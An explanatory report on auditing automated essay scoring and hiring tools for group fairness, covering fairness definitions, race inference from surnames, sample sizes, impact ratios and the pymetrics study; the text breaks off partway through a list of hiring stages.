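# Demonstrating Fairness Across Groups in Automated Scoring: Audit Methods, Their Limits and the Role of Human Benchmarks

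## What automated scoring is and what an audit has to show

Automated scoring is the use of software to give a number or a category to something a person has produced, such as an essay, a spoken answer, a job application or a session of play in an assessment game. In 1968, Ellis Page combined 30 things a computer could count in a typed essay, such as average sentence length and the number of commas, to predict the scores that people had given. The counts accounted for about half of the variation in those scores. Matthew Johnson and Daniel McCaffrey tell this history in *Advancing Natural Language Processing in Educational Assessment*, a 2023 volume edited by Yaneva and von Davier. By then, software was scoring tens of millions of responses from American schoolchildren. Singapore's education ministry has a tool called Markly for marking geography essays, and Tushara (2026) reported in *New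 AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays* that English, history and social studies would follow. In a fairness audit, someone checks whether such a system treats groups of people equitably.

The *construct* is the skill or quality that a score should measure; for a school essay, it might be the ability to organise ideas and write correct English. A *machine score* is the number or category the scoring model gives to a response or an applicant, and a *human rating* is the score one trained person gives to one response under a written scoring guide. Because raters differ, specialists also refer to a response's *true score*, the average rating it would get from all qualified raters. Averaging removes the effect of drawing a harsh or lenient rater, but if every rater marks down the same dialect, the true score will also be too low. A *group* is any set of people the auditor compares, such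 as women, Black applicants or English learners (pupils officially identified by their schools as still learning English). *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring*, a guide from the testing company ETS (McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues, 2021), says that no single list of groups suits every test.

### Three kinds of system

Since December 2023, an automated engine trained on human ratings has given the initial score to pupils' written answers in English on STAAR, the Texas state exam. The contractor Cambium Assessment describes the engine in the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical report on that spring's reading and writing tests. Software extracts *features* from each answer, which are measurable properties such as spelling, grammar, sentence variety and some related to meaning. A statistical model then combines the features into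 a score, and is fitted to match human ratings of a training sample as closely as possible. The agency told The Austin Chronicle that the sample contained 3,000 essays (*Making the Grade*, 2026). The model does not change from one pupil to the next, although in 2024 Cambium refitted it during the testing period, using new answers that people had just rated.

A general language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, needs no such sample. The user writes a prompt containing the scoring guide, the answer and an instruction to return a mark, perhaps with two or three marked examples. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2024) explain why this matters for an audit in *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*. Unless someone has further trained the model on human ratings, nothing explicitly ties its scores to how human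 raters behave, and the user may not know why it gave a particular score.

OpRaise, a Cambridge-led trial at three British universities, used this second design on 761 real undergraduate essays. The Chinese journalist 张 (2026) reported the results in *AI与人* in June. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash the full marking criteria and the expected spread of marks. The models' accuracy still ranged from 35% to 65%, and they matched the examiners' degree class only about half the time. Their marks for both strong and weak essays clustered towards the middle, and they gave higher marks to longer essays with wider vocabulary and more complex sentences. When the team resubmitted the same essay later, the mark hardly changed. Consistency alone is worth little, because a model that overvalues length will do so every time. Higher marks for complex sentences do not by themselves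 show a difference between groups, but they could disadvantage second-language writers who express good ideas plainly.

One design specific to hiring is the selection model trained on data about existing employees. An employer asks some of its staff, usually people whom managers consider successful, to complete an assessment. A developer fits a model that distinguishes them from a comparison pool, and the model then scores each applicant by resemblance to the successful staff. The games developed by the company pymetrics, which the hiring-software firm Harver acquired in 2022, work this way. Nobody rates the applicant's performance against a scoring guide, so the auditor has no true score to check the model against, only managers' opinions of existing employees.

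### From submission to decision

Unfairness can enter a Texas tenth-grader's essay score through the task, before she writes a word. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes how committees of Texas educators review each passage and question before students see it in a field test. This review matters because a passage that assumes an experience common in one group and rare in another gives the first group an advantage unrelated to writing.

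Educators then agree on sample answers that typify each score point. Human raters study these and must pass a qualifying set. Their ratings become the *training labels*, the examples developers fit the engine to. If the raters undervalue a group's writing, McCaffrey and colleagues warn, the model will reproduce the error, and the way developers weight the *features* can add another. For instance, wrong prepositions are common among people writing in a second language. They may deserve some penalty under the scoring guide, but a model can easily apply a larger one because such errors occurred alongside other weaknesses in the training sample.

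When our pupil submits her essay, the software first applies some simple rules. In spring 2024, an essay got a zero with no human check if it had eight words or fewer, mostly copied the passage, or was primarily in Spanish. The word-count rule alone applied to 9.6% of third-grade essays. Raters might well have given most of these a zero too. But when Cambium compared machine scores with human ratings for each group, it left out every answer that had triggered such a rule. If one group writes more very short essays, the word-count rule could affect that group more than others, and the comparison would not show it.

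Essays that the rules don't screen out get one machine score for ideas and another for conventions, such as spelling and punctuation. The software sends unusual or borderline essays, plus a random sample of about a tenth of the rest, to a person, whose score is final. People supplied the final score for 28.2% of the 9.7 million answers that spring.

The *cut-off* that divides passing from failing comes next, followed by the *use* of the score. STAAR results feed into the A-to-F ratings of schools, and The Austin Chronicle counted four school districts that the state had taken over since October 2025 because of low scores. An engine accurate enough to help a teacher identify students who need help may be too inaccurate for rating schools or taking over districts.

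Districts can ask for a human rescore, and the agency waives the fee if the score changes. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reported that districts made 2,758 such requests for reading exams in spring 2024 and 64,489 in spring 2026. Rescoring raised more than 13,300 reading scores in 2026, of which 58% had originally been assigned by machine and 42% by people.

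These figures are not enough to judge the machine. If people still supply the final score for little more than a quarter of answers, human-scored answers are over-represented among the corrections, but that proves little because borderline essays go to people by design and districts choose what to send back. The counts also aren't broken down by pupil group. They do suggest another way unfairness can enter, since a district with the staff and money to appeal will get more of its errors corrected than one without.

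A job application passes through similar stages, usually with fewer checks. Suppose a retailer screens applicants with games. A game that rewards fast reactions may count against an applicant with a hand impairment, even if nothing in the job depends on speed. The labels come from the retailer's own list of good employees, which reflects whom it hired and whom its managers favoured, and leaves out everyone it turned away. Even if the retailer leaves sex and race out of the data, any measurement that differs between groups can carry the same information into the features.

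Moving the cut-off can change two groups' relative pass rates even when every score stays the same. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, with centres half a standard deviation apart. A cut-off at the higher group's average passes 50% of that group and 31% of the other. Raising it by one standard deviation reduces those figures to 16% and 7%, so the lower group's pass rate falls from about three-fifths of the higher group's to about two-fifths. The effect of a score also depends on how recruiters use it. A recruiter may treat it as one piece of evidence among several or reject everyone below the cut-off without reading their applications, in which case those applicants never get the chance to show that the model was wrong about them.

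### Why a gap is not yet a bias

Suppose English learners average half a point less than other pupils on an essay. They may write less well in English because they are still learning it. They may have had worse teaching. Or the scoring may be faulty, giving their essays lower scores than equally good essays by other pupils. Any of these, or a mixture of them, could produce the same half-point gap.

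A little notation helps to separate them. Write *M* for the machine score, *T* for the true score, *G* for the group and E for an average. For any two groups *a* and *b*,

E(*M* | *a*) − E(*M* | *b*) = [E(*T* | *a*) − E(*T* | *b*)] + [E(*M* − *T* | *a*) − E(*M* − *T* | *b*)].

The vertical bar means "among members of". The left side is the gap that anyone can compute from the machine scores. The first bracket is the gap that a full panel of qualified raters would have found, and the second is whatever the machine has added or taken away. A half-point gap might consist of 0.5 and 0, or of 0.3 and 0.2, and an auditor cannot tell which from the machine scores alone. The two brackets can also cancel out. If the first is 0.2 in one group's favour and the second is 0.2 against it, the machine scores show no gap even though the engine marks that group down.

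The first bracket includes the effects of unequal schooling and any prejudice that all the raters share, so an essay score can accurately reflect an injustice. Johnson and McCaffrey, in their chapter of the Yaneva and von Davier volume, cite Caroline Gipps and Gordon Stobart's argument that a standardised test's fairness is open to question when pupils did not have equal opportunities to learn beforehand. No fix to the scoring engine would answer that objection, but not using the score to withhold diplomas might.

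The testing profession treats fairness as part of *validity*, the degree to which evidence supports a given interpretation and use of a score. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American associations of educational researchers, psychologists and measurement specialists publish jointly, state, "Fairness is fundamentally a validity issue". On this view, a score is unfair to a group if it means something different for them than for everyone else. Because validity depends on how a score is used, the same engine may be fair for giving classroom feedback but unfair for deciding who graduates. Statistics are therefore only part of the evidence, and Johnson and McCaffrey want evaluators to examine the features, the raters, how the tasks are written and the consequences for test-takers as well.

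### Three questions for the auditor

*Are groups selected at similar rates?* This is the question of American employment law, where federal guidelines of 1978 treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as a warning sign. Its formal version is **independence**, which requires that the machine score carry no information about group:

*M* ⊥ *G*, or P(*M* = *m* | *G* = *a*) = P(*M* = *m* | *G* = *b*) for every score *m*.

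The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of" and P means probability. An auditor can check independence without any measure of quality, which is an advantage when the available ratings are suspect. But because the check ignores quality, an employer who selected applicants at random would pass. Johnson and McCaffrey consider the condition too strict for educational tests because, when groups differ in skill, forcing equal scores would be unfair to the more skilled group. In employment law, a gap in selection rates therefore opens an inquiry into whether the procedure is related to the job, but does not by itself decide the case.

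*Do people whose work is equally good get equal scores?* Educational testers have asked this about individual exam questions for decades, by comparing test-takers of equal ability from different groups. The formal version is **separation**:

*M* ⊥ *G* | *T*, or P(*M* = *m* | *T* = *t*, *G* = *a*) = P(*M* = *m* | *T* = *t*, *G* = *b*).

Separation requires that, among essays with the same true score *T*, knowing the writer's group does not help predict the machine score. Johnson and McCaffrey use the term *differential prediction bias* for machine scores that are systematically higher or lower for one group at the same true score. Separation fits essay scoring well, but it depends heavily on *T*, which nobody can observe directly. If a testing programme assigns raters at random, human ratings satisfy separation automatically because *T* is defined as their average. Satisfying it is therefore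 not evidence that the raters are fair, which is why Johnson and McCaffrey insist that someone evaluate the raters' fairness first.

*Does the same score predict the same outcome?* Machine-learning researchers have made this question prominent under the name of calibration, although the psychologist Anne Cleary had already built a definition of test bias around it in 1968. The formal version is **sufficiency**:

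*T* ⊥ *G* | *M*, or P(*T* = *t* | *M* = *m*, *G* = *a*) = P(*T* = *t* | *M* = *m*, *G* = *b*).

In hiring, a later outcome such as job performance takes the place of *T*. If 70% of the men with a certain score turn out to do the job well, so should 70% of the women with that score. Separation and sufficiency have similar definitions, but separation matters more to an applicant, who knows what she can do and wants to know what score she will get, while sufficiency matters more to an employer, who sees only the score and wants to know what it implies about her.

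All three names come from machine learning, where Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan presented the conditions together in a 2019 textbook. When groups differ in the quality or outcome at issue and the scores are imperfect, a system that meets one condition may have to fail another.

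## Assembling the sample and the group labels

To check any of these conditions, an auditor needs a set of scored responses and a record of each person's group. That record is often incomplete, and the groups most at risk of unfair scoring are often the smallest.

### Choosing groups and finding their labels

Anti-discrimination law determines some of the groups to compare, such as those defined by race, sex or disability. The rest depend on how the scoring might go wrong. Nesbitt and Quesen, in *Machines Imitating Humans*, an article for the education research organisation WestEd, add groups defined by family income, multilingual pupils and pupils with special education plans. McCaffrey and colleagues also suggest comparing countries or test centres, and ask evaluators to document which groups they chose, why, and the smallest sample they will analyse. It is best to make and record these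 choices before seeing any scores, because an auditor who chooses afterwards can leave out groups whose results suggest unfairness.

Broad group labels can hide bias against a subgroup. The US census category "Asian" covers people of Chinese, Indian, Filipino and Vietnamese descent, among others, so an engine that over-penalises errors typical of Vietnamese speakers might show no gap for Asian pupils as a whole. Features of the writing are sometimes a better basis for grouping pupils than their background. Nesbitt and colleagues built an index of African American English features in pupils' answers to see whether pupils who used them lost marks.

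Race and gender are matters of identity, so the natural standard is what people say about themselves, but many decline to say. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, report that LinkedIn has self-reported race for only about 6% of its US members. Members who report their race may differ from those who don't. When the team tried to correct for this statistically, they got the direction of bias right but had trouble estimating its size.

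Administrative records, such as a school's list of English learners, are more complete, but they reflect the rules for getting on and off the list. Pupils generally leave the English learner category once they show they are proficient, so the group keeps losing its strongest writers. This exit rule causes part of the gap in average scores between English learners and other pupils.

### Inferring race from a name and an address

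When nobody has recorded race, US analysts often estimate it with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines two census tables, one giving the racial make-up of people with each surname and the other showing where people of each race live:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to"; the analyst calculates the product for each race, then rescales the products to add up to 1. Suppose that 30% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 70% are White, and that the applicant's neighbourhood houses four times as large a share of the country's Black population as of its White population. The products are 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for Black and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for White, so the applicant has a 1.2/1.9, or 63%, chance of being Black. In a real example from *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic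 Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), the surname Diaz and the postcode 90403 give an 81% chance of being Hispanic and a 13% chance of being White.

The multiplication is valid only if surname and place are unrelated among people of the same race. In *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023) give the counterexample that an Asian American named Gupta is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States. According to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024), the census also often undercounts minorities and its surname files omit many of their rarer names, so the method's errors are related to race.

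The simplest way to use the probabilities is to give each person the most likely label. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, did this for 1.85 million North Carolina voters, whose self-reported race is on public record. They used a version of BISG that adds first names, and it labelled 140,072 of the 433,825 Black voters, almost a third, as White.

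Such errors blend the groups together. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, work out the effect for two groups living in one place, assuming that names make no difference to the outcome once race is known:

measured gap = true gap × (1 − *e*₁ − *e*₂).

Here *e*₁ is the share of people labelled Black who are not Black, and *e*₂ is the share of people labelled White who are not White. If these are 20% and 10%, a true gap of 10 points shows up as 7.

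When a sample spans many places, the distortion can go the other way. Xin and colleagues matched the voters to average car-insurance premiums for their postcode, age and gender. The gap in premiums between Black and White voters was 29% larger with inferred race than with self-reported race, even though blending alone would have shrunk it by 36%. The gap grew because both the labelling errors and the premiums varied with each postcode's racial make-up and income. School quality also varies by neighbourhood, so an audit of essay scores could easily have the same problem.

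Keeping each person's group probabilities, instead of assigning everyone their likeliest label, improves estimates of group shares. Chasalow and colleagues found that, among Florida voters, using the likeliest label overstated the White share by 5.8 percentage points, while averaging the probabilities understated it by 1.4. Keeping the probabilities helps less with measuring gaps in outcomes between groups. A common method counts someone with a 61% chance of being Black as 0.61 of a Black person. This works only if race makes no further difference to the outcome once name and address are known. When race does make a further difference, the method often understates the gap. McCartan and colleagues compared Black and White voters' rates of registration as Democrats in North Carolina and found that the most popular existing estimator gave a gap of 24.1 percentage points, when the real gap was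 54.6.

Their own method, BIRDiE, gave 48.5. It assumes that the surname makes no further difference once race and address are known. That seems reasonable for an essay engine that never receives the pupil's name, but it is much less safe for software that reads CVs, because its output may depend on the name itself.

### Missing labels and privacy law

Suppose 100 applicants describe themselves as Black and an employer selects 40 of them, while another 50 Black applicants leave the question about race blank. If the employer selected none of those 50, the true selection rate for Black applicants is 27%. If it selected all of them, the rate is 60%. Auditors often drop people without labels, which amounts to assuming that they fared the same as the rest of their group. Comparing the overall scores of people with and without labels is a useful check, although similar averages do not prove the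 assumption right. The audit report should give the share of missing labels and, where possible, the range of selection rates they allow.

Labels are often missing because the law restricts collecting them. In the United States the rules differ by field. Federal credit law forbids lenders to discriminate by race, but it also generally forbids them to record race for loans other than mortgages, as Xin and colleagues explain. Regulators investigating car loans therefore used surnames and addresses to estimate borrowers' race. By contrast, the 1978 employment guidelines told employers to keep records of selection by race and sex, and federal education law requires states to report test results by race, disability, income and English learner status.

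European data-protection law allows organisations to use "special categories" of data only on limited grounds. These categories include ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) widened one of those grounds, which is detecting and correcting bias in AI systems. It had covered only providers of high-risk systems, and now also covers organisations that use such systems and providers and users of other AI. The main rules for one list of high-risk uses, which includes exam scoring and recruitment, start on 2 December 2027, according to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

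*Article 4a* sets strict conditions. An organisation may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. It must not give other parties access, and must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Read literally, the access rule may require an outside auditor to send analysis code to the company and receive only totals back. The deletion rule is also hard to reconcile with the advice of McCaffrey and colleagues to archive evaluation data in case the model needs re-evaluating. A European team could keep the scores and summary tables but might have to delete the group labels.

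LinkedIn's system shows that a company can measure gaps between racial groups without storing a list of everyone's race. One team holds race probabilities and another holds the scores. They exchange encrypted values that software can add up without decrypting, so neither team sees the other's data about any individual, and the output contains only totals. The software also randomly changes some self-reported labels before using them, so nobody can be certain what a given member answered. The system still relies on BISG, and these protections do not correct its errors.

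### Drawing the sample

A simple random sample contains few people from small groups. In *oversampling*, the auditor draws more of them, then weights the results when describing the whole population. If English learners are 10% of pupils but half of the sample, each of their essays should count one-ninth as much as any other essay in an overall accuracy figure. The need for weighting is a minor drawback in an evaluation sample. Oversampling in the training data is a harder choice, because McCaffrey and colleagues warn that it may improve fairness while making scores less accurate across the whole population.

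The sample should also cover the whole range of scores, since a pass or a distinction may depend on essays at the extremes. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, did this for a test of personal and professional skills. They split the machine scores into ten equal bands and took up to two responses from each band for each of 30 questions, for a total of 545. Simulations had shown that at least 500 responses would be precise enough to measure how altering a response changed its score. The sample would have been too small for comparing groups, as only 12 of the 318 students identified as Southeast Asian. The sample should also include blank, very short and off-topic answers, or the audit will repeat the omission in the Texas comparison.

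The audit sample should exclude any responses used to build the system. A model fits its training essays better than new ones, so testing it on the training essays overstates its accuracy. McCaffrey and colleagues extend the rule to essays that developers used to choose between competing models. With a general language model, the same reasoning applies to essays used as examples in the prompt or to refine the prompt's wording.

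Two people should independently rate at least part of the sample so that the auditor can estimate rater error. Neither should see the other's rating, the machine score or the writer's group. McCaffrey and colleagues want the raters, as well as the responses, to be representative, because if only the most experienced staff marked the double-rated sample, ordinary scoring would look more reliable than it is. The double-rated part also needs enough responses from each group.

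### How many responses are enough

The number of responses an audit needs from each group depends on how much the difference between machine score and human rating varies from one response to the next. If that difference has a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the 95% margin of error for a group's average difference is 1.96 × 0.7/√*n*, where *n* is the number of responses from the group. The margin is about 0.19 points either way for 50 responses and about 0.07 for 400.

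Comparing two groups takes more data, because both averages are uncertain. The *power* of a test is its chance of detecting a gap that really exists. To detect a gap of 0.1 points with 80% power, testing at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.7² / 0.1² ≈ 770.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many responses. Adding responses from the larger group reduces the number needed from the smaller group, but never below about 385.

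These figures assume that each response comes from a different person. If each pupil writes ten essays, and the machine's errors on essays by the same pupil have a correlation of 0.2, then 770 essays give only about as much precision as 275 independent ones. In *Automated Coding of Communication Data Using ChatGPT*, Hao, Cui and colleagues (2025) faced this problem at ETS with 8,479 chat messages written by only 431 people, who worked in teams of four. To calculate margins of error, they repeatedly resampled whole teams, and people within teams, instead of single messages.

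### Intersecting groups

Checking race and sex separately can miss a problem that affects, say, Black women. Suppose an engine scores Black women and White men 0.1 points too low, and Black men and White women 0.1 points too high. If the four groups are the same size, the average error is zero for each race and each sex.

The sample for each group shrinks quickly as categories are combined. Hao and colleagues had 35 Black participants, of whom about 20 were women if the proportion of women was the same as in the whole sample. Five racial categories, two sexes, two English learner statuses and two disability statuses already make 40 groups. A simple random sample would need about 9,600 people to include 385 from a group that makes up 4% of test-takers.

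*Partial pooling* is one remedy. The auditor fits a model to all the groups at once and pulls each group's estimate towards the average of the others, with a stronger pull on smaller groups. In the simplest version, the weight on a group's own data is

*w* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²/*n*),

where *τ* is the standard deviation of the true gaps across groups, which the model estimates, and *σ* is the standard deviation of differences within a group. Take *τ* = 0.05 and *σ* = 0.7. With 50 responses, *w* is about 0.2, so if the average gap across groups is zero, an observed gap of 0.25 points shrinks to 0.05. With 400 responses it shrinks only to 0.17.

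Most extreme results in small groups are partly luck, so the shrunken estimates are closer to the truth on average. But if the engine really is unusually unfair to a small group, shrinkage will remove most of that group's gap as if it were chance. Auditors would therefore be wise to publish the raw gaps beside the shrunken ones, and to collect more responses from any group where the two differ a lot.

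### False alarms and false reassurance

An auditor who tests many groups is likely to find some gaps by chance. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real gaps, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The Benjamini-Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps that an auditor flags. It uses each test's *p-value*, the probability of observing a gap at least as large as the one found if no real gap existed. The auditor sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*-th with a threshold of 0.05 × *k*/*m*. She finds the last one at or below its threshold, then flags that result and every one before it. With 20 tests, the smallest p-value has a threshold of 0.0025, the next 0.005, and so on up to 0.05. If the tests are independent, on average no more than 5% of flagged gaps will be false alarms. The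 correction misses more real gaps than uncorrected testing does, so an auditor might reasonably skip it when a flag only leads to a closer look, but use it before declaring that an engine is biased.

Hao and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the chat messages into five categories, such as sharing information. They then compared GPT-4o's agreement with an expert rater to the agreement between two human raters, for each of four racial groups, on each of three tasks and overall. Three of the 16 p-values were below 0.05, the smallest being 0.013. None of the three remains significant under the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which would have required the smallest to be about 0.003.

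A non-significant difference between groups does not establish that the model worked equally well for everyone. With 50 responses in each of two groups, a real gap of 0.1 points and a standard deviation of 0.7 in both, the test has only about 11% power, so roughly nine audits in ten would find no significant difference. A vendor who wanted that result could get it by keeping the sample small.

*Equivalence testing* reverses the burden of proof. The auditor chooses the largest gap that would be too small to matter, say 0.1 points, and tests whether the data rule out a larger gap in either direction. She declares the groups equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between −0.1 and 0.1. With 50 responses in each group, the interval extends 0.23 points either side of the estimate, so she cannot declare the groups equivalent even if the observed gap is zero. For an 80%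 chance of passing when there is no true gap, each group needs about 840 responses.

Choosing the margin is the hard part, because there is no statistical formula for it. Hao and colleagues call for the field to agree on how large a gap matters in practice. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. If the largest tolerable difference in kappa is 0.1, the overall results for White, Black and Hispanic participants pass, judged by the published 95% intervals, which are slightly stricter than the usual 90%. The result for Asian participants does not pass, because the model's agreement with the expert could be as much as 0.147 below the agreement between humans. On the negotiation task alone, none of the four groups passes.

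## Comparing selection rates between groups

The easiest check in an audit needs no human ratings. The auditor counts how many people in each group applied and how many the system selected, then checks whether the selection rates differ by more than chance would explain. This tests the independence condition for a yes-or-no decision rather than for every possible score.

### The impact ratio and the z-test

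A group's *selection rate* is the number of its members whom the system selected, divided by the number who applied. Its *impact ratio* compares that rate, *s*₁, with the rate of the most selected group, *s*₂:

*r* = *s*₁ / *s*₂.

Under the **four-fifths rule**, a ratio below 0.8 is low enough to draw scrutiny. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978. A small sample can easily produce such a ratio by luck, so auditors also run a *two-proportion z-test*:

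*z* = (*s*₂ − *s*₁) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)].

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants in the two groups, and *p* is the selection rate of both groups combined. When two groups have the same underlying rate, *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5% of the time. Auditors usually report *adverse impact* only when the ratio is below 0.8 and *z* is at least 1.96.

Suppose a retailer's screening games select 100 of 200 men and 54 of 150 women. The rates are 50% and 36%, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.72. The combined rate is 44%, which gives a standard error of 0.0536 and *z* = 0.14/0.0536, or about 2.6. The games have an adverse impact on women.

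The ratio alone is unreliable when groups are small. If two groups have 30 applicants each and every applicant has a 50% chance of selection, one group's ratio will still fall below 0.8 about 38% of the time. With four such groups, at least one will fall below 0.8 roughly 80% of the time, because each group is compared with the one that happened to have the highest selection rate. Adding the z-test cuts the false alarms for two groups to about 5%, but it also misses most real gaps of moderate size. If the true rates were 50% and 35%, an auditor with 30 people in each group would find adverse impact only about one time in five.

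In very large samples, even a small difference in selection rates can be statistically significant on a z-test. If a system selects 50% of 10,000 men and 48% of 10,000 women, *z* is 2.8, but the ratio of the two rates is 0.96 and few people would call that adverse impact.

The four-fifths rule is lenient when most people pass. If 95% of one group and 80% of another pass a graduation exam, the ratio of pass rates is 0.84, which satisfies the rule even though the second group fails four times as often. An auditor of such an exam should also report failure rates.

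New York City's Local Law 144 requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. Many of these tools output a score and leave the employer to choose the cut-off. For them, the city requires auditors to replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The auditor then divides each group's share by the highest share, as before.

The median may be far from an employer's cut-off. Suppose two equally large groups have scores that follow bell curves of the same width, with averages a quarter of a standard deviation apart. About 55% of the higher group and 45% of the lower group score above the median, so the ratio is 0.82 and the tool passes. An employer who interviews only people at least one standard deviation above the higher group's average would interview 16% of the higher group and 11% of the lower, a ratio of 0.67. If the auditor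 can find out the real cut-off, the ratio there is worth reporting too.

### How pooling hides a gap

An auditor also has to decide which applications to count together. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for warehouse jobs, and another 1,000 from each apply for finance jobs.

| Applications | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 50% | 60% | 0.83 |
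| Finance | 60% | 40% | 0.67 |
| Both together | 55% | 50% | 0.91 |

The finance tool fails the four-fifths rule by a wide margin, but the pooled figures pass because group B's advantage in the warehouse offsets half of its disadvantage in finance. Members of group B who apply for finance jobs still face the full disadvantage.

Pooling applicants across jobs can also create a gap that exists in no single job. Suppose the warehouse selects 60% of applicants from each group and the finance department selects 20%. If 80% of group A apply to the warehouse and 20% to finance, and group B does the reverse, the pooled selection rates are 52% for A and 28% for B, a ratio of 0.54. The gap arises only because the groups applied to the two jobs in different proportions.

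*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) points out that US guidelines call for comparing selection rates separately for each job, but New York's official example of an audit appears to merge applications for different positions, and even different employers, into one calculation. Vendors with many clients may like merging because it gives them one large sample and one number to publish. Analyzing each job separately leaves some samples too small to test and raises the chance of a false alarm, but both problems have statistical remedies, whereas nobody can recover the gaps for individual jobs from a pooled figure.

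### The pymetrics study

Bommasani and colleagues tested how much this choice matters, using data from pymetrics, the game-based hiring company. The data covered 4,197,168 applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The company had no veto over publication. Each applicant played 12 or 16 games, and a model built for the position converted the results into a score from 0 to 1. The researchers counted anyone above 0.5 as recommended. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications, and the researchers think an employer with thousands of applicants was unlikely to consider those further.

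Pooled across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio is therefore 0.90, well above the threshold. Researchers from pymetrics had reached the same conclusion in a 2023 paper, which also reported only pooled results.

The results changed when the team analysed each position separately. This analysis included only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race, and it applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction for multiple tests.

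| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with enough data | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Extra recommendations if rates had matched the most selected group's | 11,513 | 29,320 |

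For Hispanic and White applicants, fewer than 1% of positions showed adverse impact. Without the correction, the number of positions with adverse impact for Black applicants rises from 82 to 136. The researchers note that the uncorrected figure may be just as relevant to enforcement, since a regulator can investigate an employer over a single position.

A tenth of positions attracted a quarter of Black applicants' applications, probably in part because a gap of a given size is easier to detect where more people apply. These 82 positions received an average of about 490 applications from Black candidates, while the other positions tested averaged no more than about 170. Some of the smaller positions may therefore have had equally large gaps that the test missed.

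These results are more surprising because pymetrics tries to remove group gaps from its models before using them, and a company-funded study had confirmed this for seven models. The new study does not establish why gaps appeared anyway. Later applicants may have differed from the people in the data the company used to check its models. If so, an employer cannot rely on a fairness check done before launch.

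The biggest weakness in the data is that about 60% of applicants have no recorded race. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they therefore undercounted the people affected. This seems right, because some of the unlabelled applicants to the 82 positions must be Black, and more than half of all positions had too few labels to test. But the 10.6% figure could be too high or too low if people who report their race fare differently from those who don't. The study also applies a US standard to a worldwide pool. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country and more than half gave none, so many of these gaps would fall outside US law.

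### Rejection everywhere

The same data let the researchers follow individuals from one employer to another. Among people who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10% for all four. If four employers had each independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, only about 3% would have been rejected by all of them. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and 4% of them, about 21 people, were rejected for all ten. The researchers also calculated a more careful benchmark from each position's own selection rate, and rejection for every position was more common than this benchmark at every number of applications.

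Shared technology is an obvious explanation. Pymetrics stored an applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days, so one bad session could affect applications to several employers. Twelve of the games were common to all positions, and 42 models served more than one company. To see what applicants could do about this, the researchers had pymetrics run 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models. Each applicant was recommended by at least 52 models. But when the researchers considered only models whose applicant pools overlapped with those of the models a person had actually faced, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

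Some applicants may have been rejected everywhere simply because they were weak candidates for every job they tried. The study has no measure of applicants' quality, so it cannot rule this out. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues use an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, applicants were rejected everywhere about as often as independent decisions would predict. But this comparison is weak because the experimenters designed the applications to be equally appealing, so there were no weak candidates for every company to reject.

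An impact ratio would not reveal this problem in any case, because it compares groups within one position, and a person whom every model rejects may belong to any group.

### Following candidates through several stages

Most hiring has several stages, and their impact ratios multiply. If women pass each of three stages at 90% of the men's rate, every stage satisfies the four-fifths rule, but women pass all three at 73% of the men's rate. A later stage can also offset a disparity at an earlier one, so that the final rates look even.

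Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, traced such a process at Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency. The audit covers about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy, from September 2017 to September 2022. It divides the process into seven stages:

1. An employer submits a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to a member of staff, called an analyst.
3. The analyst turns the employer's requirements into filters and keywords.
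4. The analyst searches for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial platform.
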